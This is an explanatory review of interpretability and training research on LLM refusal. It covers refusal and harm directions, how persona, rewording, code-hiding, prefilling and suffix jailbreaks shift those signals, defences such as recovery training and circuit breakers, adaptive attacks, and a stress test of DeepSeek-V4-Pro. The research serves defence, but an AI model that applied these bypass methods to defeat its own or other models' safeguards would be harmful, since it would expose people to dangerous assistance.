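Researchers read the numbers in a model's hidden states, or activations, at each layer and token. They look for a direction in these numbers, meaning a pattern of differences that separates, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. They then measure how strongly a new text shows this pattern. They can also add or remove it while the model runs to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

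### One direction behind most refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that refusal largely depended on. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse even harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

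Removing the direction, which requires access to the model's internals, did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points.

Without the direction, Llama 2 could still refuse harmful requests when it had its default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). On HarmBench, attacks on the altered Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 22.6 per cent of the time with the system prompt and 79.9 per cent without it. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 4.4 and 62.9 per cent. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

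Later studies found more directions. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of unclear requests, and found a different direction for each. Yet adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it should not. One direction is evidently enough to control refusal in these models, but it does not fully describe how they refuse.

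### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues could not say what their direction represents. It might represent refusal itself, or something like danger that leads to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that close the user's turn.

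When a model mistakenly accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. Harmless requests that a model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The models therefore seem to detect harm first and determine whether to refuse at the markers. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that inserting such a marker again restored refusals.

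In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. To test whether the two directions also have different effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

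The researchers conclude that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. Their test is weak evidence for this because "No" is itself a refusal-like word. In their example of a harmful request, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", although the right answer was "Certainly". The direction may make such words more likely whatever the question. Replying to a reader of their forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agreed that "refusal" is mainly a functional label and that the direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words.

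The harm signal is also more robust than refusal, since fine-tuning the models to accept harmful requests barely changed it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's harm signal that correctly classified 75 per cent of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect harmful content.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a similar signal in 12 small models from four families, including some from which other people had removed the refusal direction. The chance that a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one averaged 0.982, and removing refusal changed this by at most 0.003. With a threshold that flagged only 1 per cent of harmless requests, the signal identified about 80 per cent of harmful ones. All the requests were plainly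 worded, so the result does not show that the signal remains when a harmful request is disguised.

### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

Arditi and colleagues studied a jailbreak that adds meaningless text, found by automated search, to the end of a request. In Qwen 1.8B Chat, this text lowered the refusal signal for 128 harmful requests to about the level of harmless ones, while random text of the same length left the signal high. They traced the effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The eight heads that contributed most to the signal normally drew on the request, but when the jailbreak text was present, they drew more on that text. The analysis covers only one model and one such text.

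Other jailbreaks work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B before and during its answers to three kinds of successful jailbreak.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewords the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
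| Hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Qwen-2.5-7B showed similar patterns. The persona case fits *Jailbroken*'s account of competing objectives, since the model registers the harm but something else outweighs refusal. The code case looks more like mismatched generalisation, because the model does not register the harm in that format. The rewording case is harder to explain because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, which doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress that direction.

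*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) also found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal at the end of the request in most of the models it examined. But the size of the drop did not clearly match how often a jailbreak worked, so hiding the harm from the model is probably only one of several ways jailbreaks succeed.

### Whether the harm signal fades during an answer

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, propose that safety alignment is shallow because the model's activations encode the harm in a request at first but lose that information as the model writes. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on last-layer activations from Llama-2-7B-Chat to distinguish 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones. The probe was right more than 98 per cent of the time at the end of the request, but its accuracy fell to about chance after a supplied compliant opening.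 They conclude that the compliant style overwrites the model's record of the user's intent.

The experiment does not establish this, because the probe was trained only on activations from the end of the request. A model may represent the same information differently at later positions, where such a probe would miss it. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of reading harm from the same layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and that removing one direction hardly affected detection by the other method. So the low similarity between Zhao and colleagues' harm and refusal directions, which they took from different positions, also does not prove that the model has two separate concepts. Their comparison of the models' mistakes is better evidence of separate concepts.

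The choice of data can also make a probe's results misleading. Zhou and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Llorente-Saguer used the same sources and had to strip the final punctuation, because AdvBench requests end with a full stop and Alpaca's usually do not. A classifier using only punctuation could have separated the two sets almost perfectly.

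Chua and colleagues ran a new search for the harm signal in the first 32 tokens of the answer and found it, even when the jailbreak had hidden the harm in the prompt. But their signal separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so it may reflect what the model has just written rather than what the user wanted. Training a new probe at every position after a neutral opening would show whether the user's intent can still be detected.

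In the persona and rewording cases, the refusal signal was also strong during the answer, but the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues think the signal comes too late to change the course set by the prompt. If so, the main weakness in these cases is that the model still has the signals but they have too little influence on the next token.

### Refusing without much reasoning

*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusal depends on a model's ability to reason. The researchers used probes to find the attention heads in the first 11 layers that best distinguished right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. They then switched off the top tenth of these heads and compared the models' answers before and after.

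| Model | Correct answers before (%) | Correct answers after (%) | Safe responses before (%) | Safe responses after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4 | 23.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7 | 33.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 32.8 | 97.0 | 98.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse by recognising surface patterns, without understanding why a request is harmful. The result does suggest that models need little from these heads to refuse an undisguised harmful request. But the table does not cover disguised requests, which might require more reasoning. An automatic judge also rated the responses, and it would presumably count irrelevant text from a damaged model as safe.

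The heads may also do something more general than reasoning. In the first 11 layers of the two models shown in the main analysis, the probes answered about half of the common-sense questions correctly, which is chance level. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads would help show whether the loss was specific to reasoning. Models that OpenAI and others have trained to reason about safety rules could depend on reasoning more than these models do.

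### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, try to explain the gap between harm and refusal from the structure of the network. They treat the input as a set of numbers that can change continuously, not as a sequence of separate tokens. A refusal-escape direction is a small change to these numbers that moves the model from refusing towards answering without altering how it interprets the harm in the request:

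$$R(X) = g(X) - P_{U(X)}\,g(X)$$

Here $X$ is the input, $g(X)$ is the change that most quickly moves the model towards answering, and $U(X)$ is the set of changes that affect the model's interpretation of the harm. The term $P_{U(X)}\,g(X)$ is the part of $g(X)$ that lies in this set.

Suppose an input could vary only in apparent harm and politeness, and $g$ is −0.9 for harm and 0.3 for politeness. Then $R$ is 0 for harm and 0.3 for politeness, so making a request more polite would move the model towards answering even if the request seemed just as harmful. If refusal depended only on perceived harm, $R$ would be zero.

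The researchers prove that $R$ is an exact sum of five terms. Four come from attention, the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately), normalisation (which rescales the activations) and the residual connections (which carry activations past a layer unchanged). The fifth, called the "terminal" term, measures how far the final choice between answering and refusing depends on something other than perceived harm.

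The contributions from normalisation, the residual connections and the terminal term vanish only under special conditions. In the theory, attention and the feed-forward layers must therefore cancel them on harmful requests, while the same layers produce useful answers to harmless ones. The trade-off between safety and usefulness follows from a property of analytic functions, which can be written as a power series near every point. If two such functions agree throughout a small region, they agree on the whole connected region where both are defined. Exact cancellation on harmful inputs would therefore also determine what the layers do on harmless inputs. If useful answers require the layers to behave differently there, no setting of the parameters can achieve both exact cancellation and usefulness.

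This argument holds only if a definable set of small changes to a harmful input contains all those that affect how the model interprets the harm. The computations must also be analytic on one connected region that contains both harmful and harmless inputs. In models that route tokens through different sub-networks, this region must lie within a single route. The cancellation must be exact throughout the harmful region, and the layers' tasks on harmful and harmless inputs must conflict. Chen and colleagues consider such a conflict likely but do not prove that every model has it.

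Neither the next-token loss nor the safety objective appears in the theorem, so it would apply equally to a model with the same architecture but different training, if that model met the assumptions. But it would rule out only an $R$ of exactly zero. An analytic function can be almost zero in one region and large in another. For example, $1/(1+e^{-20x})$ is below 0.00000001 whenever $x$ is below −1 and above 0.99999999 whenever $x$ is above 1. Another kind of training could therefore make $R$ negligible on harmful requests while keeping the model useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reducing $R$ below some threshold may be enough in practice. In addition, users can send only real tokens, which may not produce the inputs where $R$ is large.

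The experiments covered five open models and five kinds of attack, with 100 pairs of plain and jailbreak prompts for each combination. Along a straight path from the plain prompt to the jailbreak, refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. This result follows partly from the set-up, because the researchers did not measure perceived harm independently. They assumed that refusal of the plain request depended only on harm, which made $R$ zero there by definition. Changes in any positions that the jailbreak added automatically counted as leaving perceived harm unchanged. The researchers call for more independent measures.

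### How much of this structure comes from training

Most of these experiments examine finished models, so they cannot show that training had to produce this arrangement. Comparisons with earlier stages of training help show where it came from. In each model family that Llorente-Saguer tested, the harm signal was about as easy to read in the base model as in the tuned one, so the models had evidently learned during pretraining to recognise plain harmful requests.

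The forum post *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* examined 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B saved during training. The researchers added harm directions from these versions to the finished chat model. Directions from late pretraining had a modest effect, while those from any later stage had a much larger one. Tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the connection between recognising harm and acting on that recognition. This is consistent with the experiment in which a correction to the last layer alone made a Llama 2 base model refuse plain harmful requests.

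It is harder to infer from activations why tuning leaves this connection easy to break. The safety objective rewards any internal route to refusal that works on the training requests, so it may favour a simple one. But if most of those requests are plain, a simple route will work on nearly all of them, and the cause is then the data rather than the objective. Either cause could produce the same two signals in the finished model.

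When Chua and colleagues trained models further with a loss on the activations, the harm and refusal directions became much more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them. The models kept the same architecture and still assigned probabilities to text in the same way, so neither requires a model to separate harm and refusal as much as current models do.

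## Retraining experiments that try to remove the weakness

Retraining a vulnerable model can test whether better data or a better objective removes the weakness. Researchers have added new kinds of examples, changed the objective, trained directly on activations and removed harmful text from the pretraining data. These experiments keep softmax, so any improvement must come from what the model learned.

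### Training a model to turn back

Ordinary safety data contain hardly any answers that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal, so Qi and colleagues made 256 of them. Each of these recovery examples combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. During training, the model reads $x$ and the first $k$ tokens of $h$, and learns to continue with $r$.

Meta has not released the procedure it used to tune Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the researchers trained the finished chat model further. Their loss was

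$$L(\theta) = -0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - 0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Both terms are the usual imitation loss. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, $x'$ is a harmless instruction and $y'$ is the chat model's own earlier answer to it. This term discourages the model from changing how it handles ordinary requests.

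| Attack | Test set | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 supplied tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 40 supplied tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The training worked best against attacks that rely only on a compliant opening to the response. Prefilling was a fairly easy test, because the longest supplied opening was 40 tokens and training had covered openings of up to 100. Optimised suffixes, which a search program adds to the request to make a compliant opening more likely, still worked in almost a fifth of cases. A suffix stays in the context while the model writes, so it may also make the model less likely to switch to refusing later.

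The model lost little general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Scores rose slightly on MMLU (46.3 to 46.6) and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (38.3 to 39.6). They fell slightly on two mathematics tests (3.6 to 3.2 and 25.5 to 25.2) and a programming test (11.7 to 11.5). None of these tests directly measures how often the model refuses harmless requests.

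Further training on 256 harmful requests might have made the model safer even without the harmful openings. To check this, Lyu and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' data to train one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain refusals and another on refusals that followed 50 tokens of a harmful answer. They then gave each copy 50 tokens of a harmful answer. This attack succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on the first copy and 9.0 per cent on the second.

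The two copies had the same starting model, requests, refusals and type of loss, and differed only in the text before the refusal. This is strong evidence for the data-and-effort claim, at least for prefilling, because changing where the refusals appeared helped, while adding more of the usual kind did not.

The protection weakened beyond the depth covered in training. With 100 supplied tokens, the success rate on the recovery-trained copy rose to 20.9 per cent, still far below the 84.3 per cent on the other copy. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate after recovery training was 4.2 per cent with 50 supplied tokens, 20.6 with 75 and 29.0 with 100. Varying the depth during training, as Qi and colleagues did, might reduce this effect. But these models seem to have learned to stop after familiar amounts of harmful text rather than whenever an answer is harmful.

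Recovery training also gave little protection against someone who can retrain the model. Qi and colleagues found that it helped the model keep its refusals somewhat better when they fine-tuned it on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid it. Their separate method, which protects the first five tokens during fine-tuning, works much better against harmful examples, but the model learns the new task somewhat less well. After training on conversation summaries, Llama scored 50.1 with the protection and 51.7 without it. On school mathematics, it scored 37.4 with the protection and 41.7 without it. Only a company that runs a fine-tuning service can enforce this protection, because anyone who holds the parameters can train with the ordinary loss instead.

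### Why another study found a larger effect

Bach and colleagues tested recovery training on the same model. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 23.0 to 0.8 per cent, and that of optimised suffix attacks fell from 51.0 to 1.6 per cent.

Much of the difference between the two studies' prefilling figures existed before recovery training. Bach and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench and supplied a complete target sequence for each one, whereas Qi and colleagues used HEx-PHI and supplied the first tokens of existing harmful answers. Recovery training removed roughly the same share of successful prefilling attacks in both studies, 92 per cent in Qi and colleagues' test with 40 supplied tokens and 97 per cent in Bach and colleagues' test.

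The results for suffixes are harder to reconcile, since both studies used AdvBench. Recovery training removed 71 per cent of the successes in one and 97 per cent in the other. But Bach and colleagues' starting rate of 51.0 per cent has a standard deviation of 42.9 points, so the attack must have worked nearly always in some of their measurements and hardly ever in others. A low average after training could therefore partly reflect searches that failed by chance.

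The two papers' fine-tuning results are compatible because they used different training data. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, after which the recovery-trained model gave harmful answers to 4.4 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 21.4 per cent for the ordinary chat model. Qi and colleagues got their negative result with harmful training data.

Bach and colleagues also developed a method of their own, which builds their decoding penalty into the model's parameters. A student model learns to imitate a teacher with the logits

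$$u_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,u_{\text{tuned}} - 0.2\,u_{\text{base}} = u_{\text{tuned}} + 0.2\,(u_{\text{tuned}} - u_{\text{base}})$$

The teacher therefore amplifies every change that tuning made to the logits by a fifth. A second term penalises the squared logits of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the tuned model. This is a crude way to suppress them, because it pulls negative logits up towards zero as well as positive ones down.

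With this method, the success rate of prefilling fell to 0.5 per cent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 14.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16.4 for Qwen-3-8B and 44.3 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It had been at least 85.9 per cent for each of the three newer models. Scores on five general tests changed by at most 1.2 points. Many of these studies rely on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was much easier to protect than the others, so near-zero rates on it may not carry over to other models.

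### Searching for the hardest cases during training

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the answer. Lyu and colleagues found that a model can also restart a harmful answer late in a refusal, and that recovery training protects less well against this.

Their remedy borrows from adversarial training, a method from image recognition in which developers search for inputs that the current model gets wrong and train on those. For each harmful request, they build a set $A$ of partial answers with harmful text at different positions. They then pick the one from which the model most strongly favours a harmful continuation, and train it to refuse from there:

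$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \in A}\big[H_\theta(s) - R_\theta(s)\big], \qquad L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, s^*)\big]$$

$H_\theta(s)$ is the average log-probability per token of a harmful continuation after the partial answer $s$. $R_\theta(s)$ is the same quantity for the most probable of a few short refusals. The hardest cases change as the model improves, so the training data change too.

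The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of further training. The ranges cover 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Further training | Harmful text within a refusal (%) | Harmful text at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 76.6–85.8 | 75.3–84.3 |
| Recovery examples | 18.4–34.3 | 3.8–20.9 |
| Adversarial training | 2.7–5.9 | 6.5–21.2 |

Adversarial training nearly closed the gap that recovery training had left, but it did not improve resistance to ordinary prefilling. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary prefilling attacks succeeded 13.8 to 29.2 per cent of the time after adversarial training, compared with 7.1 to 22.6 per cent after recovery training. Adversarial training clearly helped against the longest supplied openings only on Llama-3.1-8B.

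The adversarially trained Llama-2 model also resisted optimised suffixes, which succeeded on 2.5 per cent of 200 HarmBench requests, compared with 34.5 per cent for the original chat model. Lyu and colleagues did not run this test on the recovery-trained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from searching for hard cases. Their main results also do not cover general ability or refusals of harmless requests. They present the method as a first step.

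### Changing what training rewards

Recovery training and the method from Lyu and colleagues change the training examples but keep the imitation loss. Su and colleagues instead changed the preference objective by giving the reference model a reminder to be ethical whenever the request is harmful. On HarmBench, this lowered the success rate of every kind of attack they tried, but the average fell by only five percentage points.

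Their experiment is a weak test of how much a better objective could achieve. Even after the modified training, the model gave harmful answers to 23.5 per cent of HarmBench requests without any attack, so it had learned only a weak tendency to refuse. Safety got worse when the researchers also added the reminder to harmless prompts, so the benefit depends on labels that mark harmful requests, which are a form of data.

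Zhou and colleagues changed both the reward and the point from which the model starts writing. Their method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{d}$$

where $m$ is the mean reward in the group and $d$ is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose one of four answers turns back to a refusal and earns −1, while the other three continue harmfully and earn −9. The mean is −7 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so the refusal has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6.

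The model would learn nothing if every answer earned the same reward. Zhou and colleagues therefore start many training answers after harmful openings, where some answers are likely to continue the harmful content and others to turn back. This provides a learning signal later in the answer, which, according to several theories, ordinary tuning lacks.

Their reward combines a general score for answer quality with a penalty for each harmful token:

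$$R(y) = R_{\text{general}}(y) - \alpha \sum_{t} \max\big(0,\; \cos(g(s_t), z) - \tau\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the model's hidden state at token $t$, and $g$ is a probe that Zhou and colleagues trained to detect harmful intent. The vector $z$ is the probe's output for the original request, and the cosine measures how similar the probe's output at token $t$ is to $z$. Tokens with similarity below the threshold $\tau$ are exempt from the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty grows as a harmful answer continues.

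On Llama-2-7B-Chat, retraining cut the success rate of prefilling from 27.1 per cent to zero and that of optimised suffixes from 47.8 to 18.6 per cent. Prefilling also fell to zero on the three newer models. An attack that hides the request in computer code still succeeded 24 to 27 per cent of the time across all four models, compared with 75 to 96 per cent before retraining. Code may keep a model from recognising the harm, in which case practice in turning back from a harmful answer is of limited use. On four tests of mathematics, programming and truthfulness, no score fell by more than 1.6 points.

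The method trains on compliant openings and optimised suffixes, so part of the test uses the same kinds of attack the model was trained on. Many of the figures for the models before this training come from earlier papers, which may have used different test conditions. The probe used in the reward reads the model's own hidden states, so training can lower the penalty by changing those states without making the answer safer. The lower attack success rates suggest that this was not the main effect.

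Zhou and colleagues also report strong resistance to harmful fine-tuning, with harmful answers to 1.8 per cent of requests, compared with 88.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. This is surprising because nothing in their objective is designed to resist later changes to the parameters, and Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model did not resist them. An independent replication would be valuable.

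### Training on internal representations

Other researchers apply the loss to the model's activations instead of its tokens. Andy Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, circuit breakers, in 2024. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe it as training with two aims. On harmless text, the activations should stay as they were. On harmful text, they should become orthogonal, or perpendicular, to the original activations:

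$$\cos(h, h_0) = \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\|h\|\,\|h_0\|} = 0$$

where $h_0$ is the activation before training and $h$ the activation afterwards. The idea is to disrupt the processing that a harmful answer requires, whatever prompt led to it. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal would then produce little of use.

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford used circuit breakers to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The method worked well on direct questions and did little damage to general ability. However, further training on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid the suppression, which shows that the knowledge had remained in the parameters. Adding latent adversarial training, which disturbs the hidden states during training, did not prevent this reversal.

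Circuit breakers depart much further from the usual safety objective than Su and colleagues' change, but ordinary fine-tuning can still undo them. A different objective therefore does not by itself make safety tuning durable. O'Brien and colleagues review earlier results that support this conclusion, in which harmful fine-tuning could undo several types of existing safeguards within a few hundred parameter updates.

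### Leaving harmful material out of pretraining

A model cannot reveal facts it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without. Their filter first checked for terms related to biological threats, and about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed. The strictest version discarded the rest. A more lenient version used a trained classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep documents that were probably harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

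The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gives 46 per cent accuracy on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

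On that second version, the filtered models scored at about the level of random guessing, while their general knowledge appeared intact. Their scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's during harmful fine-tuning, which ran for up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. By the paper's estimate, this is more than ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge either, because the models had learned little of it to begin with.

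A model trained on filtered data still gives every correct dangerous answer some probability, but nothing in its training makes that answer more likely than a wrong one. An attacker could sample many answers and still not know which were correct.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 updates are not many, since someone who can run a hundred can usually run more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous data would require rarer expertise.

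Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions based on abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breakers largely prevented this, and combining them with filtering gave the broadest protection. But no combination withstood harmful fine-tuning when the information was also in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the information may gain little from giving it to a model. This is less reassuring if the model is capable, because it could explain the information or help apply it.

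They also added false biology to the training data to try to go further than filtering. This did not help, and the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These models had no chat or safety tuning, so the experiments measured knowledge, not refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also tried to change how a model responds to harmful requests. They scored web text for harmfulness and rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers or the history behind them. They turned some of the worst passages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into educational articles about ethics. They also marked harmful text with a special tag so that, during decoding, the software could avoid continuations that made the tag likely.

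These changes cut the attack success rate for a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent without lowering its scores on standard ability tests, although the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often. The result suggests that developers can establish refusals much earlier than they usually do. Because the approach combines many changes, the overall figure does not show how much filtering contributed.

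Filtering alone seems to do little for refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of Maini and colleagues' models, and filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. Other studies found that filtered models were sometimes less robust to certain jailbreak prompts after safety tuning. Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. This fits the finding that base models learn to recognise harmful requests during pretraining.

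O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering works better on technical facts because these are precise and appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A model can pick up a willingness to comply, or to write something abusive, from almost any text, because neither requires specific facts. If this explanation is right, filtering can limit the damage from jailbreaks in a few technical fields, but it would not help much with harassment or simple fraud, which require only ordinary knowledge.

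### Attacks designed for a particular defence

Researchers often test a new defence with attacks that others developed for unprotected models. A low success rate shows that these attacks rarely work, but someone who knows the defence might easily design another that does. Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence are called adaptive attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, which ranged from protective instructions and extra training to separate filters. The attacks broke all 12 and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them, although the papers introducing the defences had mostly reported rates near zero. Against circuit breakers, the attacks succeeded on every HarmBench request tested. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by automatic judges do not explain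 these results.

People were even better at finding attacks than the automated methods. The more than 500 participants in a competition defeated every defence they faced. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

Most of the 12 defences address prompt injection, where text from a third party tries to change what an AI system does for its user. Nasr and colleagues tested only two of them against jailbreaks, and the strongest attack on each succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing power an attack would need. A defence that fails under these conditions may still stop casual misuse. They say this of filters, which they consider useful but limited.

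The 12 defences did not include recovery training, Lyu and colleagues' adversarial training or pretraining filters. The low rates for the first two therefore come mainly from attacks not adapted to them. Qi and colleagues expect that adaptive attacks may defeat their method. In Rachidy and colleagues' test of it, an attacker who controlled the logits had already succeeded more than half the time.

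Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with the history of image recognition, where training against a fixed collection of attacks repeatedly failed once attackers changed their methods. Models became meaningfully robust only when training included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack the search covered. Lyu and colleagues' results follow the same pattern so far. Their search concentrated on harmful text within refusals, and the model became much more resistant to that but hardly more resistant to ordinary prefilling.

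## What deployed systems show

Most of the retraining experiments used small open models with no other protection around them. In a commercial chat service, the company also decides what users can send, which settings they can change and which answers reach them. Tests of these services measure the protection that the public gets, but they are harder to use as evidence about training, because an attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the model.

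### Who controls decoding

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can change the sampling settings, write the start of the model's answer or retrain the model to stop refusing. A hosted model's parameters stay on the provider's computers. Users reach the model through a website or a programming interface (API), and the provider chooses how much of the decoding they can see or control.

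Providers differ on whether they allow prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's answer. Anthropic's documentation used to recommend it for controlling an answer's format, though Anthropic did not allow it when the model reasoned at length first. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), Claude models from version 4.6 onwards do not support prefilling on any cloud service. The prefilling attack that worked on Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore no longer possible through the interfaces of these newer models. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a guide for programmers, lists DeepSeek and Mistral among the providers that accept prefilling.

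Providers can also fix the sampling settings and hide the token probabilities. Each limit blocks a particular kind of attack.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Limit that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The start of the answer | Rejecting supplied openings |
| Changed sampling | Temperature or truncation | Fixed settings |
| Logit-level attacks | The scores of individual tokens | Returning only finished text |
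| Repeated sampling | Many requests | None, though usage limits raise the cost |
| Disguised requests | The user's own message | None |

These limits do not change the model. If its tuning is shallow, anyone who obtained the parameters could still exploit that weakness. The limits also do not stop the jailbreaks described in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (September 2026), which researchers found on small open models and which then worked on leading hosted ones.

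### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters and also runs the models as a hosted service. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested its DeepSeek-V4-Pro model for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and reported the results in *Security Stress Test* (May 2026). They used DeepSeek's official API, so the results apply to the service as well as to the model. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

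The model refused every harmful request when the researchers asked plainly. They then tried three attacks, which succeeded on 98 to 100 per cent of requests in every domain.

| What the attacker controlled | Success across domains (%) | Attacker's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100 | 15 |
| User's message and system prompt | 99.6 | 45 |
| User's message, system prompt and start of the answer | 99.6 | 150 |

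Prefilling required more time and access than the other attacks and achieved no more. If DeepSeek disabled it, the easiest attack would still work. That attack was a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro without modification.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and programming, unlike the models whose answers degraded under logit-level attacks.

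DeepSeek-R1, an earlier model, was also vulnerable to jailbreaks. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and Fortune (2025) reported that all of them worked. R1 also answered many plain requests under repeated sampling, while V4-Pro refused every plain request in its test. This suggests that DeepSeek's tuning has improved, although the two tests are not directly comparable. If so, the improvement did not extend to disguised requests.

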